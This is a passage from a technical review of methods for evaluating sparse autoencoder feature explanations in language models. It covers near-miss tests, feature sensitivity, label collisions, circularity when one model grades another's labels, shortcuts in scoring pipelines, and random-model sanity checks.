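An auditor can seek out near misses instead of relying on a random sample to include them. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, test labels on "close negative" sentences, chosen for their similarity to the activating ones. They report that this test shows existing methods tend to write explanations that are too broad and to ignore features with several meanings. They also report that explanations improve when they are given a structured format with separate components and when they are refined over several rounds.

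The base-rate example shows why close negatives are much more informative than random ones. Suppose the 9,999 inactive passages that the label wrongly fits all belong to a group of 20,000 passages on a related subject. A random sample of 100 inactive passages would contain about two from this group, and the label would wrongly fit about one of them. If the auditor instead drew all 100 from the group, the label would wrongly fit about 50.

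However, the 50% error rate applies only to related passages. These make up 2% of the text, so the overall error rate is still 1%. A score from close negatives therefore can't be compared with one from random negatives, and converting it into precision for natural text requires knowing how common the related passages are. The score also depends on how the auditor defines similarity, because sentences that share words with the activating examples test something different from sentences that share a subject.

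Near misses matter most for abstract labels, which often have a simpler alternative. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) applies the idea to features that seem to represent reasoning. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, starts with reasoning text that strongly activates a feature and describes versions of that text that suppress the feature. It concludes that, in the settings studied, sparse decompositions can favor simple patterns that merely occur alongside reasoning. A feature that responds to such a pattern could be active mostly on reasoning text, giving the label "reasoning" high recall, and still be inactive on reasoning in a different style.

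### Features that miss matching text

When a feature is inactive on a passage that fits its label, the label may be too broad, or the feature may activate unreliably on the concept it represents. One known cause of such mismatches is absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two possibilities by testing features without using their labels.

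Tian and colleagues collect 15 activating examples of a feature, each with ten tokens on either side of the active one. GPT-4.1 mini then writes ten new texts like them. Feature sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically written label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think this is because such labels are sometimes too general.

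Tian and colleagues tested a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. The 82 features are only 6% of the group, although Tian and colleagues describe them as "many" interpretable features with poor sensitivity. The correlation between the two scores was 0.24, so a high interpretability score is weak evidence of high sensitivity.

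Low sensitivity could result from the generator writing poor imitations of the activating examples. To check this, human annotators judged 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature, without knowing which texts were failures. They rated 79% of these as indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% for real activating text, and considered only one of the 62 unrelated. Most of the failures are therefore due to the features rather than the generator, and a label that treats the generated texts and the activating examples alike cannot have high precision on text of this kind.

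Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 in Gemma dictionaries with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues also compared smaller dictionaries of seven designs, choosing ones with a similar number of active features per token, and found that average sensitivity fell with width in every design.

These averages exclude most of the features in the widest dictionaries. Tian and colleagues included a feature only if it had at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens and at least 90% of its shortened examples still activated it. These conditions removed 51% of features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. Two million tokens make about 15,600 passages of the length they used, so a feature active in one of 10,000 passages would appear only once or twice and be excluded. The decline with width remained after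 they controlled for activation frequency, but that result covers only features common enough to test.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a different cause in TopK dictionaries, which keep only the *k* highest-scoring features at a time. They paraphrased texts and measured how often features active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. To separate the effects of width and *k*, they trained GPT-2 dictionaries with every combination of three widths and three values of *k*, three times each.

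For rarer features, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at *k* = 32 to 0.497 at *k* = 128. The error in the rebuilt activations also fell as *k* rose, so a developer who chose *k* only to reduce that error would make these features less reliable. Width made little difference to average sensitivity, which was 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 for dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features.

The cutoff in TopK explains the loss. Suppose *k* is 3 and the four highest scores are 5.0, 3.2, 2.31 and 2.30, so the feature with 2.31 is active. If a paraphrase lowers that score to 2.29 and leaves the others unchanged, the feature falls to fourth place and becomes inactive, although the model's activations have hardly changed. Huang and colleagues found that features closest to the cutoff became inactive in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Adding a training objective that keeps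 active features ranked above their closest competitors on paraphrases raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points on new texts.

This doesn't overturn the finding about width. Tian and colleagues held the number of active features, *k*, roughly constant when comparing designs, so a larger *k* can't explain the decline they saw. The two teams do disagree about the effect of *k*, because Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity rose with it.

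The tests differ enough that both results could be right. Huang and colleagues report the loss for "rare" features, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of the activations they sampled. Features active that often would count as common in a large dictionary, and their widest dictionary is smaller than the narrowest one in the Gemma comparison. Their paraphrases can also change the exact words that a feature responds to, in which case the feature should be inactive. Texts written to resemble the activating examples are more likely to keep those words.

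### Labels shared by several features

A label can be true of a feature without distinguishing it from other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) calls it a collision when several features have the same label. He analyzed 722 features from dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, with labels that human experts had written for an earlier project. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

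McCann also measures how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. With $N$ features, of which $n_a$ have the label $a$, the information in bits is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Suppose that four of eight features share a label and the other four each have their own. Identifying one of the eight takes three bits. The shared label leaves two bits of uncertainty and the other labels leave none. Half of the features have the shared label, so the average uncertainty is one bit and the labels carry two bits. For McCann's 722 features, identifying one takes 9.50 bits and the labels carry 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits are the uncertainty in choosing among about seven equally likely features.

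McCann lists 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features with one duplicate, which would leave 746 features rather than 722. The discrepancy is unexplained but too small to matter much. If all 24 missing features had unique labels, the share of features with a label collision would still be just under 80%.

A more serious problem is that the collection mixes layers and two models. Two features in different layers can both respond to plural nouns, but an auditor who knows the layer can tell them apart without the label. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. An auditor would need the collision rate for a single dictionary, which McCann doesn't give and which could be well below 82.1%.

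Mixing does not fully explain the collisions. Labels carry 61.8% of the maximum information among the Gemma features and 80.9% among the Pythia features, compared with 70.0% for the whole collection. Some collisions also occur within a single layer and component of a model. All ten features labeled "she" come from the same layer and component, as do all nine labeled "he". The 101 features labeled "plural nouns" come from only 18 combinations of layer and component, so several of them must share a dictionary.

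The collection's 15 most common labels also all concern grammatical number or gender, so a random sample of 722 features from a full dictionary would probably have fewer collisions. But McCann counts only exact matches, so "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" count as different labels. A full dictionary also has many more features that could share the same short descriptions.

Many of these collisions occur because the labels are short, averaging three words. The experts added notes to 70 features, and some of the notes distinguish features that share a label, so an audit of the labels alone would miss these distinctions. For example, notes on features labeled "plural nouns" mention algebra, scientific text and multiple languages.

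McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more often, but he didn't measure this. Exact repeats may be less common, because these labels are often longer than three words. But labels with different wording can still fail to distinguish features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines five coffee-related features in one layer, each with a different description. Words chosen to match one description activated all five features, with no clear preference for the intended one. The test is small and covers a single subject, but it avoids the problem of mixed layers and shows that counting repeated labels can miss labels that don't distinguish features.

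### Scoring discrimination

McCann gives a proof that detection scores cannot reveal collisions. If two features have the same label and are active on exactly the same test passages, any score that depends only on the label and those activations is the same for both. The proof is valid but relies on a strong assumption. If two features were active on all the same text, no description of that text could separate them, so their shared label would not be a flaw in the label.

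When the activation patterns differ, detection can sometimes reveal the problem. Suppose a feature is active on plural nouns only in algebra, but its label is just "plural nouns". Most passages where the feature is inactive also contain plural nouns, so the label would wrongly fit them and get a poor detection score. Detection is much less useful when the shared subject is rare, as with "earthquakes and landslides", because the test passages are unlikely to include any that activate only the other feature. McCann expects features that share a label to have similar activations and scores, but he doesn't test either expectation.

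His discrimination score looks for the missing passages directly. For a feature $f$, it uses a set $D(f)$ of the $k$ features that are active on the most similar sets of passages. Similarity here is the number of passages on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. For features A and B in the earthquake example, this is 950 / 1,050, or 0.90. For each similar feature $g$, the auditor draws passages $t^+$ on which only $f$ is active and passages $t^-$ on which only $g$ is active. A language model then estimates the probability $J(t, E(f))$ that $f$ is active on a passage $t$, given the label $E(f)$. The score is

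$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in D(f)} \Pr\big[J(t^+,E(f)) > J(t^-,E(f))\big]$$

This score is the share of pairs in which the label favors the right passage, averaged over the similar features. McCann gives 0.5 as the expected score for a label that fits both features equally well. When the model gives both passages the same probability, the score is 0.5 only if a tie counts as half, but the formula as written counts a tie as a failure.

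EleutherAI had tried a similar test in 2024, taking counterexamples from features with similar decoder directions. It did not fully account for similar features being active on the same text, so some counterexamples could have activated the feature being tested. McCann requires that only one of the two features be active, which removes this error. But the score then cannot be computed for features with identical activations, and for near-duplicates there may be only a few usable passages, on which the activation could be weak or accidental.

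With eight similar features and four pairs of passages for each, the model has to judge 64 passages. McCann estimates that this takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score, but Paulo and colleagues already used 200 passages per feature for detection in their main comparisons. Finding the similar features may be the larger burden, because it requires activation records for the whole dictionary.

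McCann also proposes a correction that needs less compute, which divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009. This penalizes a correct label for recurring in other layers, where the repetition may be harmless. It also doesn't penalize a vague label unless another feature has exactly the same wording, so an explainer could avoid the penalty by varying its phrasing. The discrimination score doesn't have that weakness, but McCann has not yet tried it on any labels.

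## Is it circular for a language model to explain and grade features?

McCann's discrimination score, like detection, fuzzing and simulation, relies on a language model to interpret the label. All four are open to the objection that they are circular, because one language model is used to check labels written by another.

According to this objection, the explainer receives passages and activation values but doesn't observe what a feature does inside the subject model. Paulo and colleagues describe its usual job as finding a pattern in that data. The scorer is also a language model trained on similar text, so it probably groups subjects and uses words much as the explainer does. A high score may therefore show only that the two models interpret the label the same way, while a person who reads it gets the wrong idea of the feature.

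Suppose a feature is active on crime fiction, and the explainer labels it "deception" because many crime stories involve lies. The test has 50 activating passages, all from crime fiction, of which 20 contain a lie, and 50 inactive passages, of which two contain a lie. A human reader who accepts only passages with a lie classifies 20 activating and 48 inactive passages correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 68%. A scorer that associates deception with crime fiction, as the explainer did, accepts all 50 activating passages and rejects the same 48 inactive ones, for 98%. The label scores well because the two models share this association, but an operator who used the feature to detect lying would get alerts on crime fiction whether or not it contained a lie.

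### Three forms of circularity

The objection covers three situations, which need different remedies. One is self-grading, the common practice of having the same model write the labels and grade them. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 for both tasks, and *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B for both when comparing sparse autoencoders with transcoders, a related type of network. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders, runs its automated interpretability test with GPT-4o mini.

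Self-grading distorts scores more than comparisons between them. If Llama interprets its own wording unusually well, it will probably overrate the labels for both types of network by a similar amount, so the difference between them may still be about right.

Language models from different developers can share blind spots, because much of their training text probably overlaps. For example, a feature might respond to the layout of recipes, but two models might both focus on the food. Using a different language model as the scorer avoids self-grading but may leave the blind spot.

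In self-explanation, the subject model describes its own features. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) gave a model prompts such as "What does X mean?", replaced its activations at X with a scaled copy of a feature's decoder direction, and used the model's answer as the explanation. SAEExplainer and SAEVerbalizer later trained models to do this. Because the explainer receives a direction from inside the subject model, the objection that it receives only text and activation values doesn't apply. However, the label now depends on how well a model can report on its own activations, and Meng and colleagues describe this ability as unreliable and sensitive to how one asks when the model hasn't been trained for it.

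### Why a false explanation can fail

The main reply to the objection is that detection, fuzzing and simulation tests check the scorer's answers against activations measured in the subject model. If the explainer and scorer agree that a feature is about earthquakes but it is active on recipes, the scorer will choose the wrong passages and the label will get a low score. GPT-4 wrote and graded OpenAI's neuron explanations, and most of them still scored poorly.

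Prediction tests differ in this respect from tests where a language model's opinion is itself the result. The agreement measure for SAEVerbalizer is of the second kind, because a Qwen model compares the new label with the old one and its judgment is not checked against measured activations. The charge of circularity is therefore much stronger against this measure than against detection.

Bills and colleagues warned that a neuron might represent a concept "that humans don't understand or have words for", and the reply doesn't cover this case. If neither model can express what a feature responds to, the label will usually score poorly, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the feature has no clear meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* makes the related point that a feature's own interpretability is hard to separate from how a pipeline writes and grades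 its explanation.

The explainer's and scorer's errors can also cancel out. If the explainer confuses hawks with falcons, it may write "falcons" for a feature that is active on hawks. A scorer with the same confusion will pick the hawk passages, giving the false label a high score, while a scorer that distinguishes the two birds will give it a low one. The measured activations therefore expose errors that only one model makes, but not shared errors.

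*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found serious errors even in the explanations that GPT-4 had scored highest when grading its own work. Those high scores might also be due to the extra weight that OpenAI's test gave to the strongest activations. A high score also doesn't show that the explainer is honest, because a label can predict activations well and still leave out something important.

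The reply also depends on the scorer needing the label to answer correctly. If the scorer can work out the answers from the test passages alone, a false label can pass.

### Getting the right answer without the label

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for structural shortcuts, details in the construction of test passages that reveal the correct answer. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of a GPT-2 small dictionary. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B each did the scoring in 500 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it in one.

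A feature typically had 20 activating passages and five inactive ones. Neuronpedia had cut the activating passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which fell on the middle (ninth) token in 91.3% of them. The pipeline marked every token whose activation was at least 30% of the passage's highest, and these nearly always included the ninth.

An inactive passage has no peak, so the pipeline chose random tokens to mark. But it reset the random number generator each time, so the marks fell in the same positions in all of a feature's inactive passages, and almost never on the ninth token.

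Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" if the ninth token has a mark and "no" otherwise. The rule uses neither the label nor the words of the passage. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models (Gemini averaged 0.864 and Llama averaged 0.812).

Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in inactive passages were instead at independent random positions, one would fall on the ninth token about one time in five, since there are on average 3.6 marks among 17 tokens. The rule would then have an expected score of 0.880 and would beat the language models in 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not significantly more than half.

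Another rule avoids most of this uncertainty because it uses only the number of marks. Inactive passages averaged 3.6 marks and activating passages averaged 1.9. They differ because the pipeline counts every active token when it decides how many marks to put in the inactive passages, but marks only the more strongly active tokens in the activating ones. The rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, regardless of where the marks in the inactive passages were.

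Chen found similar shortcuts in other public data. The scores in the last row are correlations, and the others are balanced accuracies.

| Test data | What the rule uses | Rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Mark on the center token | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
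| EleutherAI's current pipeline | Mark on one fixed token | 0.978 | not tested |
| OpenAI's neuron simulations | Order of the passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The Gemma result comes from only 27 runs on 12 features. Those passages had 127 tokens and the peak could be anywhere, so the center rule scored only 0.552, but the number of marks still revealed the answer. EleutherAI's current pipeline no longer centers passages by default, but it marks the same token position in every 32-token inactive passage, and only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there. Chen built these passages with the pipeline's code, so there were no stored scores to compare.

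OpenAI's files list the five passages that most strongly activate each neuron first. Predicting activation throughout those five gave a higher correlation than GPT-4's simulations did. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-4 used the rule. *SAEBench* also centers its passages but shows them to the scorer without marks, so rules based on marks cannot work there.

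### Whether the shortcuts affect the results

A scorer may not use an available shortcut. Chen looked for passages in which the center mark pointed to the wrong answer and found only 16 for each of three scorers. The scorers accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages that had no center mark and rejected all five inactive passages that had one. These few cases suggest that the scorers rarely relied on the center mark.

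The number of marks is harder to rule out as a cue. Scorers did better on features where the count rule also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The scorers may have been using the count, or both they and the rule may do well on features with sharp, isolated activations.

A scorer trained on such passages can get most of its score without labels. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from labels and stored passages, and its average correlation on unseen features was 0.526. The same model trained without labels reached 0.438, which is 83% as high. It still had the passages, so it may have learned both where the peaks are and which words tend to activate features. When Chen tested the version trained with labels on passages without the position cue, its score fell to 0.193.

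If a shortcut raised every score by the same amount, an auditor could still use the scores to rank features. Chen tested this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 49 features twice, once on the stored passages and once on new passages without the position cue. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732. Jev's scores on the stored passages had a lower correlation, 0.512, with the scores of a rule that always predicts activation at the center. Under the criterion Chen set in advance, these results did not show that the shortcut reorders features.

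The test did not show that the order is safe either. It used one scorer, one dictionary and 49 features. In artificial rankings that mixed the position cue with genuine scores, the criterion didn't detect the problem until the cue had a weight of about 0.6, so the test could have missed a smaller effect on the ranking.

The scores did fall, from an average of 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the new ones, and they were lower for 44 of the 49 features. Part of the fall may be because the new passages were longer and a larger share of them were inactive. Even so, scores from different pipelines are clearly not comparable.

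### Shuffled explanations and rules that ignore the label

An auditor can measure how much a feature's score depends on its label by substituting another feature's label and rerunning the test, a check called the shuffled explanation control. The passages, marks and scorer stay the same, so any remaining score must come from something other than the correct label. Instead of only swapping labels, controls with untrained models or dictionaries change the features and then write new labels for them.

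Chen applied the control to 64-token passages cut from ordinary web text. Each feature had about five passages that activated it, with the peak at a random position, and five random passages. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. The best rule that always predicts activation at one fixed position scored 0.015, even though Chen chose the position after seeing the results. At least two scorers therefore use the labels, and an auditor can run one of them without a commercial service.

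Llama's result is weaker than it looks. Chen also used the true activations to find the best position to predict for each feature, and this method scored 0.171. Jev clearly beat that score, but Llama did not. The comparison is harsh because a real scorer wouldn't have the true activations, but it shows how much of a modest correlation can come from one well-chosen position.

The shuffled control isn't enough alone. A scorer given the wrong label might reject nearly every passage, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The same scorer might rely on the marks whenever the label seems plausible, so the gap between 0.5 and its usual score would make the real label look more informative than it is. Chen therefore counts a score as evidence about a label only if the scorer beats the best rule that ignores the label on the same passages, and a shuffled label brings its score down to that rule's level or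 below. The stored GPT-2 fuzzing scores fail the first condition, averaging 0.838 against the rule's 0.979.

Simulation needs one more check, because a simulator can get a positive correlation by recognizing which passages are active without finding the right tokens. Chen divides the correlation into two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-v)(1-u)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{vu}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between predicted and real activations after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the passage averages. The fraction $v$ is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between passages, and $u$ is the same share for the predictions. The first term of the sum is the contribution from finding tokens within passages, and the second is that from telling passages apart.

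Differences within passages contributed 0.285 of Jev's 0.331, and differences between passages contributed 0.045. In OpenAI's neuron data, by contrast, a predictor given only each passage's true average activation scores 0.288 on 400 neurons, well above GPT-4's 0.160. The overall correlation therefore can't establish that GPT-4 found the right tokens.

These controls catch tests that a scorer can pass without the label, but not self-grading or shared blind spots. In the crime fiction example, the scorer would do well with the label "deception" and badly with a shuffled one, and no rule based on marks would match its score. The misleading label would pass every check because it does convey information from one model to the other.

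### Removing shortcuts from the test passages

Cutting passages at random offsets removes the position cue, because the peak can then fall anywhere. Chen first tried joining four stored passages, which only moved the peaks to four predictable places. A rule that predicted activation at those places scored 0.496, slightly higher than Jev's 0.476.

For fuzzing, the marks in active and inactive passages also have to follow the same pattern. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of marks in activating and inactive passages, the balanced accuracy of any rule based only on marks is at most

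$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)\big)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For example, a rule might use only whether the center token has a mark. If 90% of activating passages and 10% of inactive ones have a mark there, the distance for this cue is 0.8 and the rule can reach a score of 0.9. If the percentages are equal, the distance is zero and the rule can do no better than 0.5.

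Chen proposes copying the marks for each inactive passage from a randomly chosen activating passage of the same length for the same feature. The positions and number of marks then have the same distribution in both groups. This follows mathematically, but Chen hasn't built or scored any such passages, so the effect on real scores is unknown.

The explainer and the scorer should also work from separate texts. Chen found that EleutherAI's current pipeline uses the same random seed to select examples for both, and that ten of the 50 activating test passages for every feature had already appeared in the explainer's prompt. A label that describes only those ten passages would get a fifth of the activating passages right without describing the feature in general. This overlap would be a problem even if the explainer and scorer were different models.

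Using separate texts does not prevent a model from reproducing published answers it has memorized. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examined a language-model system that explains which parts of a model perform a given task. The system appeared competitive with human experts on six published cases, but the paper warns that such systems may reproduce known findings through memorization or informed guessing. Public neuron labels pose a similar risk. Chen could not rule out that Jev's training data included OpenAI's 2023 release, but the activations for the new web passages did not exist before the study.

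An auditor who creates new passages has to process them exactly as the dictionary requires. For this GPT-2 dictionary, that means adding a beginning-of-text marker. When Chen left the marker out, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.082 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.978 when it was included. An audit with that mistake would have rejected good labels because the activations were wrong.

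### Swapping the explainer and the scorer

The direct way to avoid self-grading is to have two models write labels and test each other's. Delisle and Tan (2026) did this in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* while studying a different problem. In some language models, a few extremely large activation values put almost all the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries with and without that direction and tested whether removing it made features easier to explain.

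Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B each wrote labels, and each tested the other's labels on passages from separate Wikipedia articles. The table gives average AUROC for the 100 features whose removal most damaged the subject model's predictions, in the standard dictionary and in the one trained without the dominant direction.

| Subject model | Qwen writes, Mistral scores | Mistral writes, Qwen scores |
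|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 to 0.727 | 0.665 to 0.715 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.551 to 0.732 | 0.669 to 0.743 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.835 to 0.742 | 0.831 to 0.733 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.761 to 0.768 | 0.728 to 0.757 |

Scores changed in the same direction under both arrangements for all eight subject models in the study, so the direction doesn't depend on one particular pairing. For Gemma 2 9B, though, neither change was distinguishable from zero.

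The size of the change depended heavily on which models explained and scored the features. For GPT-2 it was 0.257 with Qwen as the explainer and 0.049 with Mistral, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. A developer who ran only the first pairing would report an improvement about five times as large as one who ran only the second. Because the explainer and the scorer changed together, it is unclear from these results which one caused the difference.

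The agreement was also weaker on harder passages. Delisle and Tan repeated the test with passages on which the feature being tested was inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction was active. For GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the change then went in different directions under the two arrangements. One change was no larger than 0.01 in each case, so the difference may be noise, but it means that swapping models cannot replace a test on near misses.

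This design prevents self-grading without measuring how much difference it makes. To measure that, an auditor would also need each model to grade its own labels. Write $S_{AB}$ for the score when model A writes the labels and model B grades them. The average advantage from self-grading is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(S_{AA}+S_{BB}-S_{AB}-S_{BA}\big)$$

Suppose A's labels score 0.80 when A grades them and 0.72 when B does, while B's labels score 0.76 when A grades them and 0.74 when B does. The two scores for A's labels alone suggest an advantage of 0.08. But A also scores B's labels higher than B does, so some of that difference is due to A being a better scorer in general. The formula removes that part and gives an advantage of 0.03.

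Nobody appears to have published this measurement for feature explanations, and results from other kinds of grading give little reason to assume it would be positive. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models as judges of written answers. Eight favored their own answers, nine were biased against them and three showed almost no bias. Bias scores ranged from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These judges rated the quality of a text, whereas a detection scorer uses a label to make predictions, so the same biases may not appear.

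Another option is to have a fixed third model score the explanations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) had Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini explain the same features and used a different model to score both sets of labels. A difference in scores between the two sets can't come from a change of scorer, although one explainer's style may still be easier for the scorer to use.

The same work includes a test with paraphrased labels, on the reasoning that if scores vary substantially between paraphrases, the scorer is responding to wording instead of meaning. This test could expose a code shared by two models. If someone replaced "deception" in the crime fiction example with "statements intended to make someone believe something false", the scorer might no longer associate the label with crime fiction, and the score would drop. If the scorer associated both wordings with crime fiction, the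 test would miss the problem.

When a model explains its own features, a different check is needed, because giving the label to another scorer tests the description but not the model's account of itself. The label must predict activations on new text, as a label from an outside explainer must. SAEExplainer's tests partly meet this requirement by measuring whether text written from a label activates the feature, but SAEVerbalizer's agreement measure does not meet it.

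None of these arrangements removes a blind spot that all the language models share. Removing it requires human judges or tests that need no judge, and human results can be ambiguous too. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, explanations by human interpretability researchers scored 58%, compared with 82% for an automated agent and 84% for EleutherAI's pipeline. The scorer may have understood machine-written explanations better, or the researchers' explanations may have been worse. The post suggests that feature quality may limit the scores more than the explanation method does. Asking people to predict activations from both sets of explanations would help separate the first two possibilities.

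## Random controls and repeated runs

Shuffling the explanations tests whether a score depends on the label, but it leaves the model and the dictionary unchanged. Researchers have also scored dictionaries for untrained models, and dictionaries with parts that stay random during training. A score that measures what a model has learned should be much lower for these random controls and should stay about the same when repeated on another sample of text, but the usual scores often fail both tests.

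### Dictionaries for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, choosing sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Like most current language models, they are transformers. The researchers compared five versions:

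- the ordinary trained model
- the model at step 0, with the random weights it had before training
- a re-randomized model, with random numbers in every weight matrix that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- a re-randomized model that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input
- the trained model with noise as its input, so that "bridge" has a different random vector every time it occurs

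Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 random features in each dictionary and then graded them, mainly by fuzzing. For the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped. Only the version given noise as input scored near 0.5, which is chance. Fuzzing scores can therefore stay high when the model has learned nothing, although they fall to near chance when tokens have no consistent vector.

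The overlap was weaker in small models. Random versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer models. Heap and colleagues tested only the Pythia family.

Their examples suggest why random models can score well. One feature in a re-randomized model is active on the word "tasks", and its label is about tasks, responsibilities and jobs. A random layer still processes the same token similarly each time, so the dictionary can assign a feature to that token and the explainer only has to describe one word. The label can still be wrong. Another feature is active on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but Llama described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

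To measure how far a feature depends on single tokens, Heap and colleagues used entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that is active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, average entropy rose in later layers. In the random models it tended to be lower, and the features with high entropy usually had poor labels. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels, a difference that the average label score does not show.

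A poor dictionary can also have an average score similar to a better one's. For Pythia 1B, the researchers trained a dictionary with only twice as many features as the model has dimensions and four features active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately than their standard dictionary, yet its labels scored about as well.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized part of the dictionary instead. They built three controls:

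- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns normally.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start at random and can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights are random and never change, while the activation thresholds and the directions learn normally.

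They compared these controls with fully trained dictionaries on three tasks. For interpretability, GPT-4o mini labeled 200 random features per dictionary, then classified 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages for each feature. For probing, the researchers picked the one feature that best distinguished passages about a concept, such as a profession or a language, and used it to classify passages. Guessing scores 0.5 on these two tasks.

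Causal editing tests whether features can change one fact without changing others. Researchers copy selected feature values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

The controls' headline scores were very close to the trained dictionary's. The controls scored 0.87 on interpretability (0.90 for the trained dictionary), 0.69 on probing (0.72), and 0.73 on causal editing (0.72), but no single control achieved all three scores. The table averages scores from three training runs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that selects the highest values across a batch of tokens.

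| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen control also scored well on interpretability, averaging 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for labels because a label describes when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. A dictionary with random directions can still learn to respond to real patterns in the text, but the interpretability score falls when the activation patterns themselves are random.

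The soft-frozen control is also not fully random, because training could turn a random direction a long way towards a real feature. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the starting one, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

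Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature, but a similarity of 0.6 might be enough for these tasks. Their stricter version supports the argument better. When they required a similarity of 0.95 to the starting point, which leaves at most about 0.31 for any perpendicular direction, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

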